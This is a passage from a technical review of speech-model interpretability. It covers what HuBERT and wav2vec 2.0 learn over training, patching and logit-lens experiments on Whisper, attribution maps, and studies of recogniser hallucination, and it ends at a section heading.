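Tanibata and colleagues, whose results for finished networks appear in the previous section, trained HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 on English audiobooks. They wanted to know whether a network learns the melody of speech before its individual sounds, as infants arguably do. They trained probes for three melodic properties (pitch in hertz, pitch relative to the speaker's own range, and which syllable is stressed) and two properties of speech sounds (where one sound ends and the next begins, and which phoneme it is). The F1 scores from the best layer were:

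| Property | After 100 steps | HuBERT, end of training | wav2vec 2.0, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries between sounds | 0.65–0.68 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Pitch relative to the speaker | about 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Stressed syllable | 0.58–0.60 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Phoneme identity | about 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Pitch in hertz was also readable early, with an R² of about 0.82 in the lowest layers by 10,000 steps. Boundaries were readable almost at once, but phoneme identity took most of training, so the split between melody and speech sounds doesn't explain the order. Tanibata and colleagues argue that the network learns features closer to the sound itself first. A boundary often coincides with an abrupt change in the spectrum, whereas identifying a phoneme means ignoring variation caused by the speaker and by neighbouring sounds.

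It's doubtful that the networks learned the boundaries in those first 100 steps. In Hsu and colleagues' standard HuBERT recipe, the step size rises steadily from zero over the first 8% of training, or 20,000 steps in the first stage. The first 100 steps add up to about a quarter of one full-sized step, so the network is still close to its random starting state. Much of the boundary score must therefore come from the network's architecture, the sound itself and the probe.

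Guessing may also contribute to the score. A boundary counts as correct if it is within 20 milliseconds of the true one, and Huo and Dunbar estimate that phonemes last only about 65 milliseconds on average. Boundaries placed blindly at regular intervals would often count as correct, but Tanibata and colleagues give no score for such guessing. They do acknowledge that they lack a non-speech control.

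The rise in the phoneme identity score is much harder to explain away. HuBERT's score rose from 0.18 to 0.48 by 5,000 steps and 0.60 by 50,000, by which point wav2vec 2.0 had reached 0.75. At the end of HuBERT's first stage, the probes did best on fricatives such as "s" and nasals such as "m". Affricates, such as the "ch" in "cheese", were among the hardest at first but improved the most in the second stage.

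### Changing the targets moves the phonemes

HuBERT's two training stages offer a rare chance to see how changing one part of training affects the layers. The targets in the first stage are groups of acoustically similar frames, while those in the second are groups of the first network's activations, here from its sixth layer.

The second stage trains a new network from random parameters, and only the labels carry over from the first. If the original network had continued training instead, any change in its layers might have come from the extra steps. Starting over makes it possible to compare the two networks after 250,000 steps each. They have the same layout, recordings and type of loss, but different targets.

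Tanibata and colleagues found that phoneme identity was easiest to read from layer 5 in the first network and from layer 9 in the second. A linear probe gave the same two layers. The best layer is a fragile statistic, however. In the first network it won by less than 0.002, and the team trained each network only once. They rely more on averages over groups of layers:

| Layers | First network, 250,000 steps | Second network, 400,000 steps |
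|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 5–8 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 10–12 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

These averages are more reliable, but they compare networks with different amounts of training, so the study alone does not fully rule out the extra 150,000 steps as the explanation for the change.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, Huo and Dunbar (2025) trained four networks for 250,000 steps each. Two used HuBERT's usual loss and two used wav2vec 2.0's, with its decoys. In each pair, one network had first-stage targets and the other had second-stage targets. They measured how closely each layer's activations could be made to correlate with phonemes, words and speakers.

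The choice of loss made little difference. With first-stage targets, the correlation with words peaked at about 0.60 in layers 6 and 7 and fell almost to its starting level by the last layer. With second-stage targets, it peaked at about 0.66 in layer 9 and fell much less. Correlation with the speaker, by contrast, dropped in the last layers of the second-stage networks. A wav2vec 2.0 model trained for 500,000 steps still resembled the first-stage networks, so longer training alone doesn't produce the second-stage pattern.

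The number of groups also rose from 100 to 500 between the stages, which could have contributed. But a third-stage network, again with 500 groups, correlated even more strongly with words and less strongly with speakers in its last layers. The origin of the targets therefore seems to matter as well as their number.

Huo and Dunbar suggest that the middle layers form abstractions and the last layers convert them into whatever the targets require. When the targets are acoustic, the last layers have to return to acoustic detail. Targets taken from a middle layer already omit some of that detail, so the last layers can keep the phonemes and words. The acoustic description behind the first-stage targets also leaves out much of what distinguishes voices, and each training recording contains only one speaker, so the network never has to compare speakers. This would explain the loss of speaker information,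 but Huo and Dunbar haven't tested this hypothesis.

The second-stage Dutch HuBERT models had higher peak scores than the first-stage ones on every level beyond acoustics, including parts of speech and syntax. Yet parts of speech and syntax were no easier to decode from the layer that supplied the second-stage models' targets than from the non-speech network. The second-stage models must have learned grammatical structure that could barely be decoded from that layer.

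### Does the order follow distance from the sound?

Both studies found the same general trend, but neither measured "distance from the sound" independently. Without such a measure, researchers could end up calling a property abstract because the network learned it late. Abstraction is also easy to confuse with timescale. In the Dutch syntax test, the average sentence lasted about four seconds and the average word about a third of a second, so the network must combine information over much longer stretches to learn syntax. De Heer Kloots and colleagues think that timescale may account for most of the order they observed. It can't account for all of it, because phoneme boundaries and phoneme identities concern equally short stretches of sound but have very different learning curves.

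Stress fits the trend in one network but not the other. Tanibata and colleagues group it with the surface properties of the sound. In wav2vec 2.0, the stress score had made about 97% of its total gain by 50,000 steps, compared with 88% for phoneme identity. In HuBERT, the figures were about 57% for stress and 72% for phoneme identity. This is weak evidence against the trend, because the stress test used only 4.6 minutes of speech and HuBERT's total gain includes its second stage.

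Word meaning is a more serious exception. In some of the Dutch networks, the scores for meaning and for distinguishing homophones levelled off before the score for word form, although meaning is surely further from the sound. The tests for meaning and homophones may be detecting form. The team measured meaning by comparing the network's activations with numerical descriptions of words derived from text, and these descriptions partly reflect how words are built. Words that a dictionary lists as homophones can also differ slightly in pronunciation.

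Orhan and colleagues found direct evidence of this problem when they tested whether distances between nouns in a network matched distances in a hierarchy of meanings, where "dog" is close to "hunting dog". Networks trained on French, music or environmental sound scored in the same range as those trained on English. Since "hunting dog" contains the sound of "dog", a network can place the two close together without representing what either means. The English networks separated categories of meaning somewhat better than the others, so similarity in sound may not fully explain the scores.

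The order also depends on how researchers decide when a property has been learned. De Heer Kloots and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to every score and marked the step at which the score reached 95% of its maximum. A property that starts with a high score reaches this mark sooner. Given HuBERT's final scores in English, sound boundaries would reach it after half to two-thirds of their improvement, but phoneme identity only after 93%.

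HuBERT's second stage is the hardest to reconcile with the shared conclusion. In wav2vec 2.0 and first-stage HuBERT, scores for acoustic properties levelled off first, then those for speech sounds, syllables and words as a group, and finally those for parts of speech and syntax. In second-stage HuBERT, the curves ran much more in parallel, and the first to level off were those for speech sounds and syllables, the properties that were easiest to read in the layer that supplied the targets. If the order depended only on how far each property is from the sound, new targets shouldn't have changed it. The results fit better with the idea that networks first learn whatever is closest to their targets. The two rules predict nearly the same order when the targets are acoustic.

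### From order to cause

A fixed order might suggest that each level is built on the one before, but it could equally mean that some properties are easier to learn or help more with the task. Khorrami, Cruz Blandón and Räsänen (2023), in *Computational Insights to Acquisition of Phonemes, Words, and Word Meanings*, show how little the order reveals about the method of learning. Their network learned from spoken descriptions of photographs, using a weighted mixture of two losses:

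L = (1 − α) L(hidden sound) + α L(matching pictures)

With α at 0.1, the network was trained mostly to predict hidden sound, and with α at 0.9, mostly to match whole descriptions to pictures. In both cases phonemes emerged first, then words, then meaning, with a lot of overlap.

Researchers have to interfere with training to show that one level depends on another. De Heer Kloots and colleagues propose suppressing word forms throughout training to see whether syntax still emerges. They point to similar experiments on text models in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), which also reports that these models acquire grammatical ability in abrupt stages.

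Another intervention shows that early learning can have lasting effects in speech recognisers. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) trained recognisers on one language and then switched them to another, to imitate children adopted abroad. After a switch from German to French, the network's score for predicting German text from speech soon fell to 25.9%, barely above the 25.4% it achieved with shuffled audio. But traces of the first language remained, mainly in the lowest four of 12 layers. Across the experiments, such networks relearned their first language 14% faster than networks that had never heard it learned it. The advantage disappeared when the team replaced the lowest layers with those of a network that lacked the early exposure. The lowest layers therefore contained something that helped with relearning, which probe scores alone couldn't have established.

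Probe scores also don't measure transcription. De Heer Kloots and colleagues fine-tuned several checkpoints for speech recognition, mainly to confirm that training had worked. For one wav2vec 2.0 model, the word error rate on a Dutch benchmark was 82% at 100 steps, 85% at 1,000, 69% at 10,000 and 32% at 100,000. Most of the improvement came after the acoustic score had levelled off. Many other scores were still rising at that point, so the comparison doesn't show which of these gains, if any, improved the transcripts.

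A recogniser's training figures can improve before its transcripts do. *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes a recogniser that joins Whisper's encoder to a language model and trains only a small part of the combination. Early in training, one of its losses was falling steadily and it was choosing about half the pieces of text correctly in tests, but its output was common words in order of frequency, such as "the of to he", with no relation to the recording. The finished system had a word error rate of 6.6%.

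None of this explains why predicting hidden sound should lead a network to represent words or grammar. Hsu and colleagues argued from intuition that filling a gap requires a good description of the audible part and a sense of how speech usually continues. Yeh, Bell and Tang (2026), in *Learning Speech Representations with Variational Predictive Coding*, observe that HuBERT's design rested on experiments and supply a principle for it. They start from the goal of predicting one part of a recording from the rest, and introduce a label z for each hidden frame. The cost per frame is then

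−log p(z | audible sound) − log p(hidden frame | z)

The second term is small if the label describes the frame well. HuBERT starts by grouping similar frames, which reduces this term, and then trains the network, which reduces the first. Yeh and colleagues showed that reducing both terms at the same time gives better results, including in speech recognition.

Neither term refers to words, however. Suppose the gap falls in the middle of "aspirin". A network that represents the whole word can predict the missing sounds better than one that represents only the sounds on either side, so learning words should lower the loss. To predict when a network will learn words, a theory would also have to show how much learning them lowers the loss compared with learning simpler local patterns. It is even harder to predict when a network will learn grammar, because grammar affects a gap of a fifth of a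 second much less directly. Orhan and colleagues suggest that speech carries cues to syntax. If so, pauses and changes of pitch at the ends of phrases may help a network learn some grammar from the sound.

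## Which features does a recogniser use to choose its words?

A probe can read the speaker's gender from Whisper's encoder, but the decoder might not use that information. Attention weights, which set how much each position contributes to another, can also mislead researchers about what the network relied on. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, cites studies of text models in which researchers changed the weights drastically and got the same predictions. To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the output changes.

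### Patching and ablation

Patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure with a text model:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations. The model continues with "Paris".
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in". It continues with "Rome".
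3. Run it on the Colosseum sentence again, but insert the saved Eiffel Tower activations at one component, such as a single layer.

If the third run produces "Paris", the activations at that component are enough to change the answer. Researchers repeat the third run for every component to find which ones have this effect.

Glazer and colleagues, who brought the method to Whisper, write the patched activation as

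ã = (1 − α) a(original) + α a(reference)

Here a(original) is the component's activation for the recording under study, a(reference) is its activation for another input, and α sets the strength of the patch. At α = 1, the reference activation fully replaces the original. Ablation, a simpler method, sets ã to 0, which removes the component's contribution and tests whether the output depends on it.

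The effect of a patch depends on its direction. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes*, Maghsoudi and Mishra (2026) studied a network that turns brain recordings into sound, using data from one person who spoke sentences aloud and also imagined speaking them. Patching activations from the spoken sentences into the imagined ones improved the output, so the spoken activations were sufficient for better decoding. Patching the other way made the output for spoken sentences much worse, so the spoken activations were also necessary for decoding speech spoken aloud. As a control, they compared the most influential groups of channels with randomly chosen groups of the same size, and the random groups always helped less.

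Such experiments are still uncommon in speech research, which relies mostly on observation, according to *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (2026). In one of the successful experiments, Aparin and colleagues adjusted sparse-autoencoder features in Whisper's encoder, and false detections of speech fell by 70% with almost no increase in word error rate, so at least some of those features affect the output.

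### The "white lice" experiment

Glazer and colleagues used patching to study why recognisers sometimes write an expected word in place of the spoken one. They synthesised 700 sentences, each containing an unlikely word that sounds like a likelier one. For example, the voice says "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice". Whisper wrote the likelier word in 153 sentences, and Qwen2-Audio, which joins Whisper's encoder to a language model, did so in 251. Those transcripts were otherwise correct.

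The team then took these failed sentences and patched activations from white noise into components of the encoder and decoder. Surprisingly, the noise often corrected the transcript:

| | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with the likelier word | 153 of 700 (21.8%) | 251 of 700 (35.8%) |
| Spoken word restored, in total | 136 (88.9%) | 176 (70.1%) |
| Restored by patching the encoder | 130 (85.0%) | 171 (68.1%) |
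| Restored by patching the decoder | 126 (82.4%) | 147 (58.6%) |

Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder, and not just the decoder, holds expectations about context and meaning, which can override the sound.

The strength of this evidence depends on when a sentence counts as restored. The paper doesn't state the rule, but the totals strongly suggest one. The encoder and decoder rows for Whisper add up to 256, but only 136 sentences were restored, so 120 of them must appear in both rows. A sentence could therefore count as restored without having a single cause. Within the encoder, too, one successful patch was probably enough, because replacing all of the encoder's activations with noise would leave nothing of the recording.

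That rule gives each sentence many chances. Whisper's encoder has 32 layers with an attention block and a feed-forward block in each, which makes 64 components even before we count the separate heads inside the attention blocks. Suppose every patch had only a 3% chance of turning "rice" into "lice", independently of the others. The probability that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.97⁶⁴ ≈ 0.86

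This is close to the 85% in the table. Real patches wouldn't be independent, but the calculation shows that a high restoration rate is possible even if no component contributes much to the error.

Each patch could plausibly have a small chance of success. If the decoder gives "rice" a probability of 0.50 and "lice" 0.45, many disturbances could put "lice" first, and when "rice" is wrong, "lice" is likely to be the spoken word because the two sound so similar. Applying the same patches to sentences that Whisper got right would test this. If a correct "lice" became "rice" about as often, the patches would merely be adding noise that reverses close decisions. Glazer and colleagues report no such control. They could also have chosen the best component using half of the sentences and tested it on the other half.

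Noise is a questionable reference. When Zhang and Nanda studied how the text model GPT-2 XL recalls facts, corrupting the prompt with noise made the layers around layer 16 look especially important. The peak at those layers almost disappeared when they used similar real prompts instead. They suspect that noise puts a network into states that ordinary inputs never produce, and recommend swapping in real inputs. For the "lice" sentences, researchers could use two recordings with an identical "white lice", one in a sentence about cooking and the other in a sentence about hair. Patching between them would change the context without changing the sound of the word.

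Qwen2-Audio's results aren't independent confirmation either, because its encoder is an unchanged copy of Whisper's. But Qwen2-Audio wrote the more likely word in at least 98 sentences where Whisper didn't. In those sentences, the encoder's output was good enough for one decoder to avoid the mistake, so Whisper's decoder must have contributed to it.

Even a well-controlled effect in the encoder may not involve meaning. The encoder combines information from different moments of a recording, and its training data surely contained "white rice" far more often than "white lice", so it could favour the familiar sequence of sounds without representing anything about food. The experiment shows that disturbing the encoder can change which of two similar words appears, but the claim about meaning needs stronger evidence.

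### When does the decoder settle on a word?

The decoder's last step multiplies its final activations r by a matrix E, which has one row for each possible piece of text. The result is a list of scores, and software converts these into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the activations of an earlier layer l:

z(l) = E r(l)

Researchers can then see which piece the decoder would have chosen if it had stopped at that layer. The saturation layer is the earliest layer after which the top choice no longer changes.

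Glazer and colleagues tried this on 100 recordings in each of six languages. In Whisper, the average probability of the final choice stayed low until about layer 20 of 32 and then rose sharply. At around layer 25, the five highest-scoring pieces also began to sound more like the chosen one. This would fit the last layers choosing between similar-sounding candidates, such as "rice" and "lice". From about layer 29, the piece after the current one often appeared among the top ten, so the decoder's activations already contained some information about what followed.

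The early layers are harder to interpret because training fitted E only to the final layer's activations. At layer 1, the lens gives Whisper's top piece a probability of about 1, but this high value disappears within a few layers and is more likely to be an artefact of the method than an early decision. A low probability at layer 15 is as ambiguous as a low probe score. Researchers would need to patch the layer to learn whether it affects the choice.

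### What the decoder writes from unfinished encoder work

The encoder lens skips the encoder's upper layers. Using 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese, Glazer and colleagues took the activations after a given layer, rescaled them as the encoder normally does at the end, and passed them to the decoder.

Up to about layer 22, Whisper's decoder mostly wrote nothing or only punctuation. Between layers 20 and 27, it sometimes wrote a fluent sentence that began like the recording and then departed from it. One speaker says "Yes, I need repose" and goes on to describe an upsetting day, but working from layer 26, the decoder wrote "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." Layers 27 to 30 often led to endless repetition, and only the last two layers gave proper transcripts. The change can be abrupt: in an English example published by Glazer and colleagues, layer 30 produced "They worry me" over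 and over, while layer 31 produced the whole passage with one letter different from the final version.

Qwen2-Audio produced the phrase "Kids are talking by the door" at least once for 390 of the 400 recordings, whatever the language. Glazer and colleagues suspect that the model memorised it from a collection of acted emotional speech. Other outputs mixed sounds from the recording with invented words. A Spanish recording that begins "Todo el día" became "tudor eliot" at layer 25 and a sentence about a director of photography called Todd Elmore at layer 27. Apparently the decoder could use the opening sounds and then continued with something plausible.

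The decoders were trained on finished encoder output, so these results reflect how a decoder responds to unfamiliar input as well as what the layer contains, and can't be read simply as successive drafts of the transcript. Whisper's decoder got almost nothing from layer 5, for example, although a probe on that layer identified which of four accents a speaker had 59.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The results also depend on which decoder is used. Glazer and colleagues report that Qwen2-Audio transcribed reliably from the last five layers, including layers that made Whisper repeat itself, though in the Spanish example only the last two gave the complete sentence. A layer can therefore contain most of the information needed for a transcript even if Whisper's decoder can't use it.

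### Marking the parts of the sound that mattered

Other researchers leave the activations alone and change the recording. They hide parts of the spectrogram, measure how the probability of a word changes, and draw a saliency map of the parts with the largest effects. The basic score for a hidden part is

S = p(t) − p̃(t)

where p(t) is the original probability of the word t and p̃(t) is its probability with that part hidden.

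Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Phonetics*, applied this to a 113-million-parameter recogniser they had trained on English. Their software grouped the elements of each spectrogram by energy, hid each group with a probability of one half, and repeated this 20,000 times. They kept the top 3% of elements for each word and compared these with the frequencies phoneticians consider distinctive.

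The important frequencies in vowels are formants, which are resonances of the vocal tract. People identify vowels mainly by the first two, and the recogniser seems to rely on much the same cues. The map marked the first formant in 71% of men's vowels and 65% of women's, and the second in 74% and 72%, but the third in only about 47% and the fourth in 29%. The results for consonants varied more. The map marked the strongest frequency of "sh" about three-quarters of the time, but that of "f" only 20% of the time for men and 8% for women. "F" has no clear peak, and Fucci and colleagues suggest that the recogniser uses more diffuse cues for it.

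Loudness could explain part of the match with vowels. A formant is a peak in energy, and hiding the loudest parts of a word may disrupt recognition most, whatever the recogniser has learned. Comparing the maps with one that marks the loudest 3% would help settle this. The study also covered only the 2,191 of 3,150 recordings that the recogniser transcribed without error, and it didn't include "r" or "l".

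### Why this word and not another?

An ordinary map for "rice" marks everything that supports the word, including the vowel and final consonant that it shares with "lice". Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, developed a contrastive score that asks what favoured the target word t over an alternative f:

S = p(t) / (p(t) + p(f)) − p̃(t) / (p̃(t) + p̃(f))

Suppose a recogniser gives "rice" a probability of 0.90 and "lice" 0.01, and we hide two parts of the word in turn:

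| Hidden part | "rice" | "lice" | Ordinary score | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| First consonant | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The vowel looks more important on the ordinary score, but hiding it halves both probabilities and leaves the choice between the words unchanged, so its contrastive score is zero. An older method, which subtracts the fall in p(f) from the fall in p(t), would still rank the vowel first, with a score of 0.445 against 0.19.

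Conti and colleagues tested the score on speech translation. In Italian, "curious" in "I am curious" must be either the masculine "curioso" or the feminine "curiosa", and the speaker's voice may influence which one the network chooses. In translations into French, hiding the top 5% of marked elements changed feminine forms to masculine in over 70% of the cases where the network still produced one of the two words. Masculine forms changed only about 30% of the time. Conti and colleagues conjecture that the network uses the masculine by default, in which case there would be no cue to remove. They suggest using the score on words that sound alike, and the "lice" sentences would be a natural test.

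### Do the explanations hold up?

A faithful explanation marks the parts of the input that affected the output. The usual test is to delete those parts and check whether the output changes. *What Did the MLLM Hear?* (2026) did this for 1,025 sound events mentioned in captions written by audio language models. The event disappeared from the new caption in 59.5% of cases. Its probability fell to about 40% of its original value on average, but the probabilities of other events in the same recording also fell, to about 57%. The deletions removed 37% of the sound energy on average, so some of the effect probably came from general damage to the recording.

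In *Listening with Attention*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods for marking the sound that Whisper uses to choose a word. Their own method combines the decoder's attention weights with tests of how strongly each layer affects the word. It scored 0.45 on a deletion measure where lower is better, against 0.58 for plain attention weights and 0.72 for LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple model to the effects of hiding parts of the input. The researchers stress that such measures are proxies and don't prove that the marked sound caused the word.

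Ranjan and colleagues also checked whether a map points to the moment when the speaker said the word. *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?* (Wu, Bell and Rajan, 2023) had used a similar standard for phonemes, and its best version of LIME ranked the right moment among the top three segments 96% of the time. This kind of test assumes the network relied on the sound of the word itself. If a recogniser writes "rice" because of the surrounding words, a faithful map should mark those words, but the test would count that as a mistake.

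A good method should also give consistent explanations. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues tested this in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025). They fine-tuned nine copies of wav2vec 2.0 with different random seeds to identify speakers, their gender or the content of spoken commands. The copies were at least 99% accurate and almost always agreed with one another, but their explanations agreed much less. When the team compared the top 20% of marked elements between copies, the overlap was mostly below 60%, and for LIME it was barely above chance. Shen and colleagues blame the methods, on the assumption that such similar copies use the same cues. But the copies may have reached the same answers from different cues, in which case some of the disagreement would reflect real differences between them.

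Agreement was high only when the team hid whole words, and only for the spoken commands, where one or two words determine the answer. The results depend heavily on the choice of unit. Hiding a few of the thousands of measurements in a second of sound has a tiny, noisy effect. Whole words are easier to interpret but too coarse for transcription, because hiding all of "rice" can't show which part of the word distinguishes it from "lice". Phonemes would be a natural compromise, but neighbouring phonemes overlap in time, and hiding one creates an abrupt gap that real speech doesn't have. Even a precise map needs interpretation. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026), a paper on detecting fake speech, points out that a highlighted region shows where a network is sensitive but not what linguistic evidence it found there.

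### How close is a full account of one word?

To explain fully why Whisper wrote "rice" for "lice", researchers would have to identify the sounds that favoured each word, trace how the encoder combined them with the rest of the sentence, and show which parts of the decoder turned the result into a higher probability for "rice". They would also have to predict which changes to the recording or the activations would reverse the choice. A saliency map roughly identifies the relevant sounds, the logit lens suggests at which layers the choice becomes visible, and the patching results show places where noise can change the word. These experiments used different recordings and partly different networks, so together they don't explain any one transcript.

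Researchers have come closer with text. In the small language model GPT-2, they identified a group of attention heads that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Zhang and Nanda found that simple patching detected at most one of the three main heads that copy the name, and that recovering the whole group took a more precise form of patching and a lot of manual inspection. That work explains one narrow kind of sentence, which the model receives as text. Explaining "white lice" would also require showing how Whisper gets from the sound to the words.

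## Why does a recogniser write words nobody said?

When Whisper writes "rice" for "lice", the mistake resembles the sound. Recognisers also produce hallucinations, fluent text that corresponds to nothing in the recording. Researchers can easily reproduce this fault and have studied it in several ways, which makes it a good test of how well they understand these networks.

Hallucinations take several forms. A recogniser may transcribe a sentence more or less correctly and then add another. For example, a speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper continued with "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." It may also write text for a recording with no speech, often a stock phrase such as "Thank you for watching". Or it may get stuck in a loop. Glazer and colleagues report that when someone says "hey" ten times, Whisper can write the word hundreds of times.

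### The *Careless Whisper* study

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, measured hallucination in OpenAI's Whisper service in April and May 2023. They used 13,140 segments of speech, averaging ten seconds each, from interviews with 437 people. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The team transcribed every segment twice, picked out those where the two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the actual speech, and checked them by hand. They found hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses invented text that was the same in both transcripts.

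The two runs produced 312 transcripts with hallucinations, and the team judged 38% of these harmful. Some added violence or sexual innuendo, some invented names, relationships or illnesses, and some thanked viewers or gave a web address. In one, a speaker describes the rescue of a father and a cat, and Whisper adds a "blood-soaked stroller".

Hallucinations occurred in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that long pauses are a cause, since 41% of the aphasia group's recording time contained no voice, compared with 15% of the control group's. Within each group, however, the share without voice differed little between segments with and without hallucinations. For speakers with aphasia, it averaged 42.4% in segments with hallucinations and 40.6% in the rest. In the team's regression, which also accounts for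 age, education and other factors, raising this share from 15% to 41% multiplies the odds of a hallucination by e^(0.951 × 0.26), or about 1.3. Ten extra spoken words multiply them by e^(0.056 × 10), or about 1.75. Pauses seem to contribute to hallucinations, but they are a weak predictor of which segments will contain them.

In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it still hallucinated on only 12 of the 187 segments. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced no hallucinations on the same segments. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had selected those segments because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison couldn't reveal recordings where only another service would fail.

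### How often it happens in newer recognisers

Other companies' recognisers do hallucinate. For *HALAS* (2026), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues had people listen to 3,611 short clips from company earnings calls and mark any words in the transcripts that had no counterpart in the audio. The seven recognisers, four based on Whisper and three from Nvidia, each hallucinated on 21.4% to 43.8% of the clips. The team had chosen clips on which the recognisers disagreed strongly, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. Some transcripts with hallucinations had a WER as low as 6.25%, or one error in 16 words, so a low WER doesn't rule out hallucination.

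How often a recogniser writes words nobody said depends most on the recording. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) covers standard speech benchmarks, *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) includes noisy phone calls, and *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) uses clips of noise. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tests recent versions of Whisper on silence, music and other sounds.

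| Recording | Recognisers | Share with invented text |
|---|---|---|
| English benchmarks | Six built on language models | about 0.01% |
| Speech that switches between languages | The same six | 0.3–1.8% |
| Noisy phone calls | Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral | up to 20% |
| Noise | Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR | 25–29% |
| Silence with faint room noise | Whisper large-v3 | 62% |
| Music | Whisper large-v3 | 97% |

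The problem rarely shows up in standard speech collections because their editors cut recordings down to the speech. Zolkepli ran large-v3 on thousands of clips from several collections and counted obvious failures, meaning loops or words where a separate detector found no voice. The rate was 54.7% for uncut YouTube clips, 0.41% for podcasts and YouTube videos cut to the speech, and 0.01% for a carefully curated collection.

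Reported hallucination rates also depend on how hallucination is defined. Whisper's software has a filter that discards text if the decoder gives a special no-speech marker a probability above 0.6 and has low average confidence in the words. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, counted text that remained after no-speech filtering on a collection of city noises and got a rate of 76% for large-v3. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* reports 96% for the same network and collection, a figure calculated from the filter's two scores without reading the text. Zolkepli adds that some widely used software for running Whisper leaves the filter out.

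### Transcripts that don't match the sound

One suggested cause is Whisper's training data, which includes internet transcripts that were not all checked by hand. Suppose a video's subtitles read "Thank you for watching" while closing music plays. During training, the loss on this clip falls if the decoder learns to write that phrase when it receives music. A user would consider the phrase a hallucination, even though it matches the training data.

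The wording of the hallucinations supports this account. Zolkepli's list of 40,891 hallucinated phrases in 100 languages includes the Russian for "to be continued" and the Malay for "thank you for watching". On 4,421 clips without speech, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched a phrase on the list, but most of the list came from earlier Whisper output, so the match mainly shows that Whisper repeats itself. In *HALAS*, ten phrases made up an average of 55% of each recogniser's hallucinations, but the most common included "you", "okay" and "good", which are weaker evidence because they could come from almost any speech.

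Outsiders can't count the mismatched clips in OpenAI's unpublished recordings, but they can train the model further on different data and see what changes. Zolkepli fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 in 33 ways, each with two sets of clips. The first set was mostly silence, music and noise with empty transcripts. The second added 22,845 clips in which a synthetic voice really says the phrases Whisper tends to invent.

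With the first set, most of the resulting networks still wrote words on 80 to 98% of the clips without speech. They also recovered fewer of the stock phrases that a voice really said, at most about 60% compared with 70% before. One network wrote words on only 7% of the clips, but it recovered just 29% of the spoken phrases, and its WER on audiobooks tripled. Adding the spoken phrases reduced invented text in 31 of the 33 pairs and improved recovery of spoken phrases in 32.

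Zolkepli concludes that a recogniser has to learn when the same words are right and when they are wrong. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the extra clips also cut the share of clips with empty transcripts from 77% to 47%. Adding the same number of clips of ordinary speech would have shown whether the stock phrases made the difference. Even when changing the data successfully alters the behaviour, it doesn't explain how the behaviour arose.

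The data could also spread the fault to other networks, because several companies train recognisers on Whisper's transcripts after filtering out the hallucinations. Zolkepli argues that these recognisers never learn to leave a transcript empty and so hallucinate too, but he didn't test any of the ones he names. *Calm-Whisper* (2025), however, cites a finding that Distil-Whisper, the best known of these recognisers, hallucinates less than Whisper on long recordings.

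### A decoder that works as a language model

In a silent recording, the encoder's output contains no information about words, but Whisper's decoder must still give probabilities to every possible piece of text and to the end-of-text marker. Suppose it gives "Thank" a probability of 0.35 and the marker 0.30. The software writes "Thank", and the text alone then makes "you" very likely, so a slight preference at the first step is enough to produce a fluent sentence.

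If this account is right, recognisers with weaker language modelling should invent fewer sentences. Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, tested two Nvidia recognisers on about 10,000 recordings, many of them noisy or distorted. One produces text from the encoder's output alone, while the other also uses a small network that processes the text so far. The team had a large language model judge the transcripts that differed drastically from the correct text. Of these, 1 of 185 from the first recogniser was a fluent invention, compared with 8 of 116 from the second. The difference is in the expected direction, but the counts are small, and the recognisers also differ in depth and training data.

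Sayed and colleagues then disrupted the link between sound and text by skipping the encoder's last block. The first recogniser mostly produced garbled fragments, and the second mostly produced loops. None of the 354 outputs they judged, including some from other interventions, was a fluent hallucination. They conclude that fluent hallucination requires the text to lose its connection with the sound, but that this loss isn't enough. But in a similar test by Glazer and colleagues, described in the previous section, Whisper sometimes produced sensible but unrelated sentences from unfinished encoder output. A stronger language model in Whisper's decoder would explain the difference, though nobody has compared the networks under the same conditions.

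The decoder can't be the whole explanation, because the encoder's output varies from one noise to another. The steering study trained classifiers on the encoder's activations to predict which clips without speech would get past Whisper's filter. For large-v3, the classifiers scored a clip that got past the filter higher than one that didn't about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Attention that loses its place

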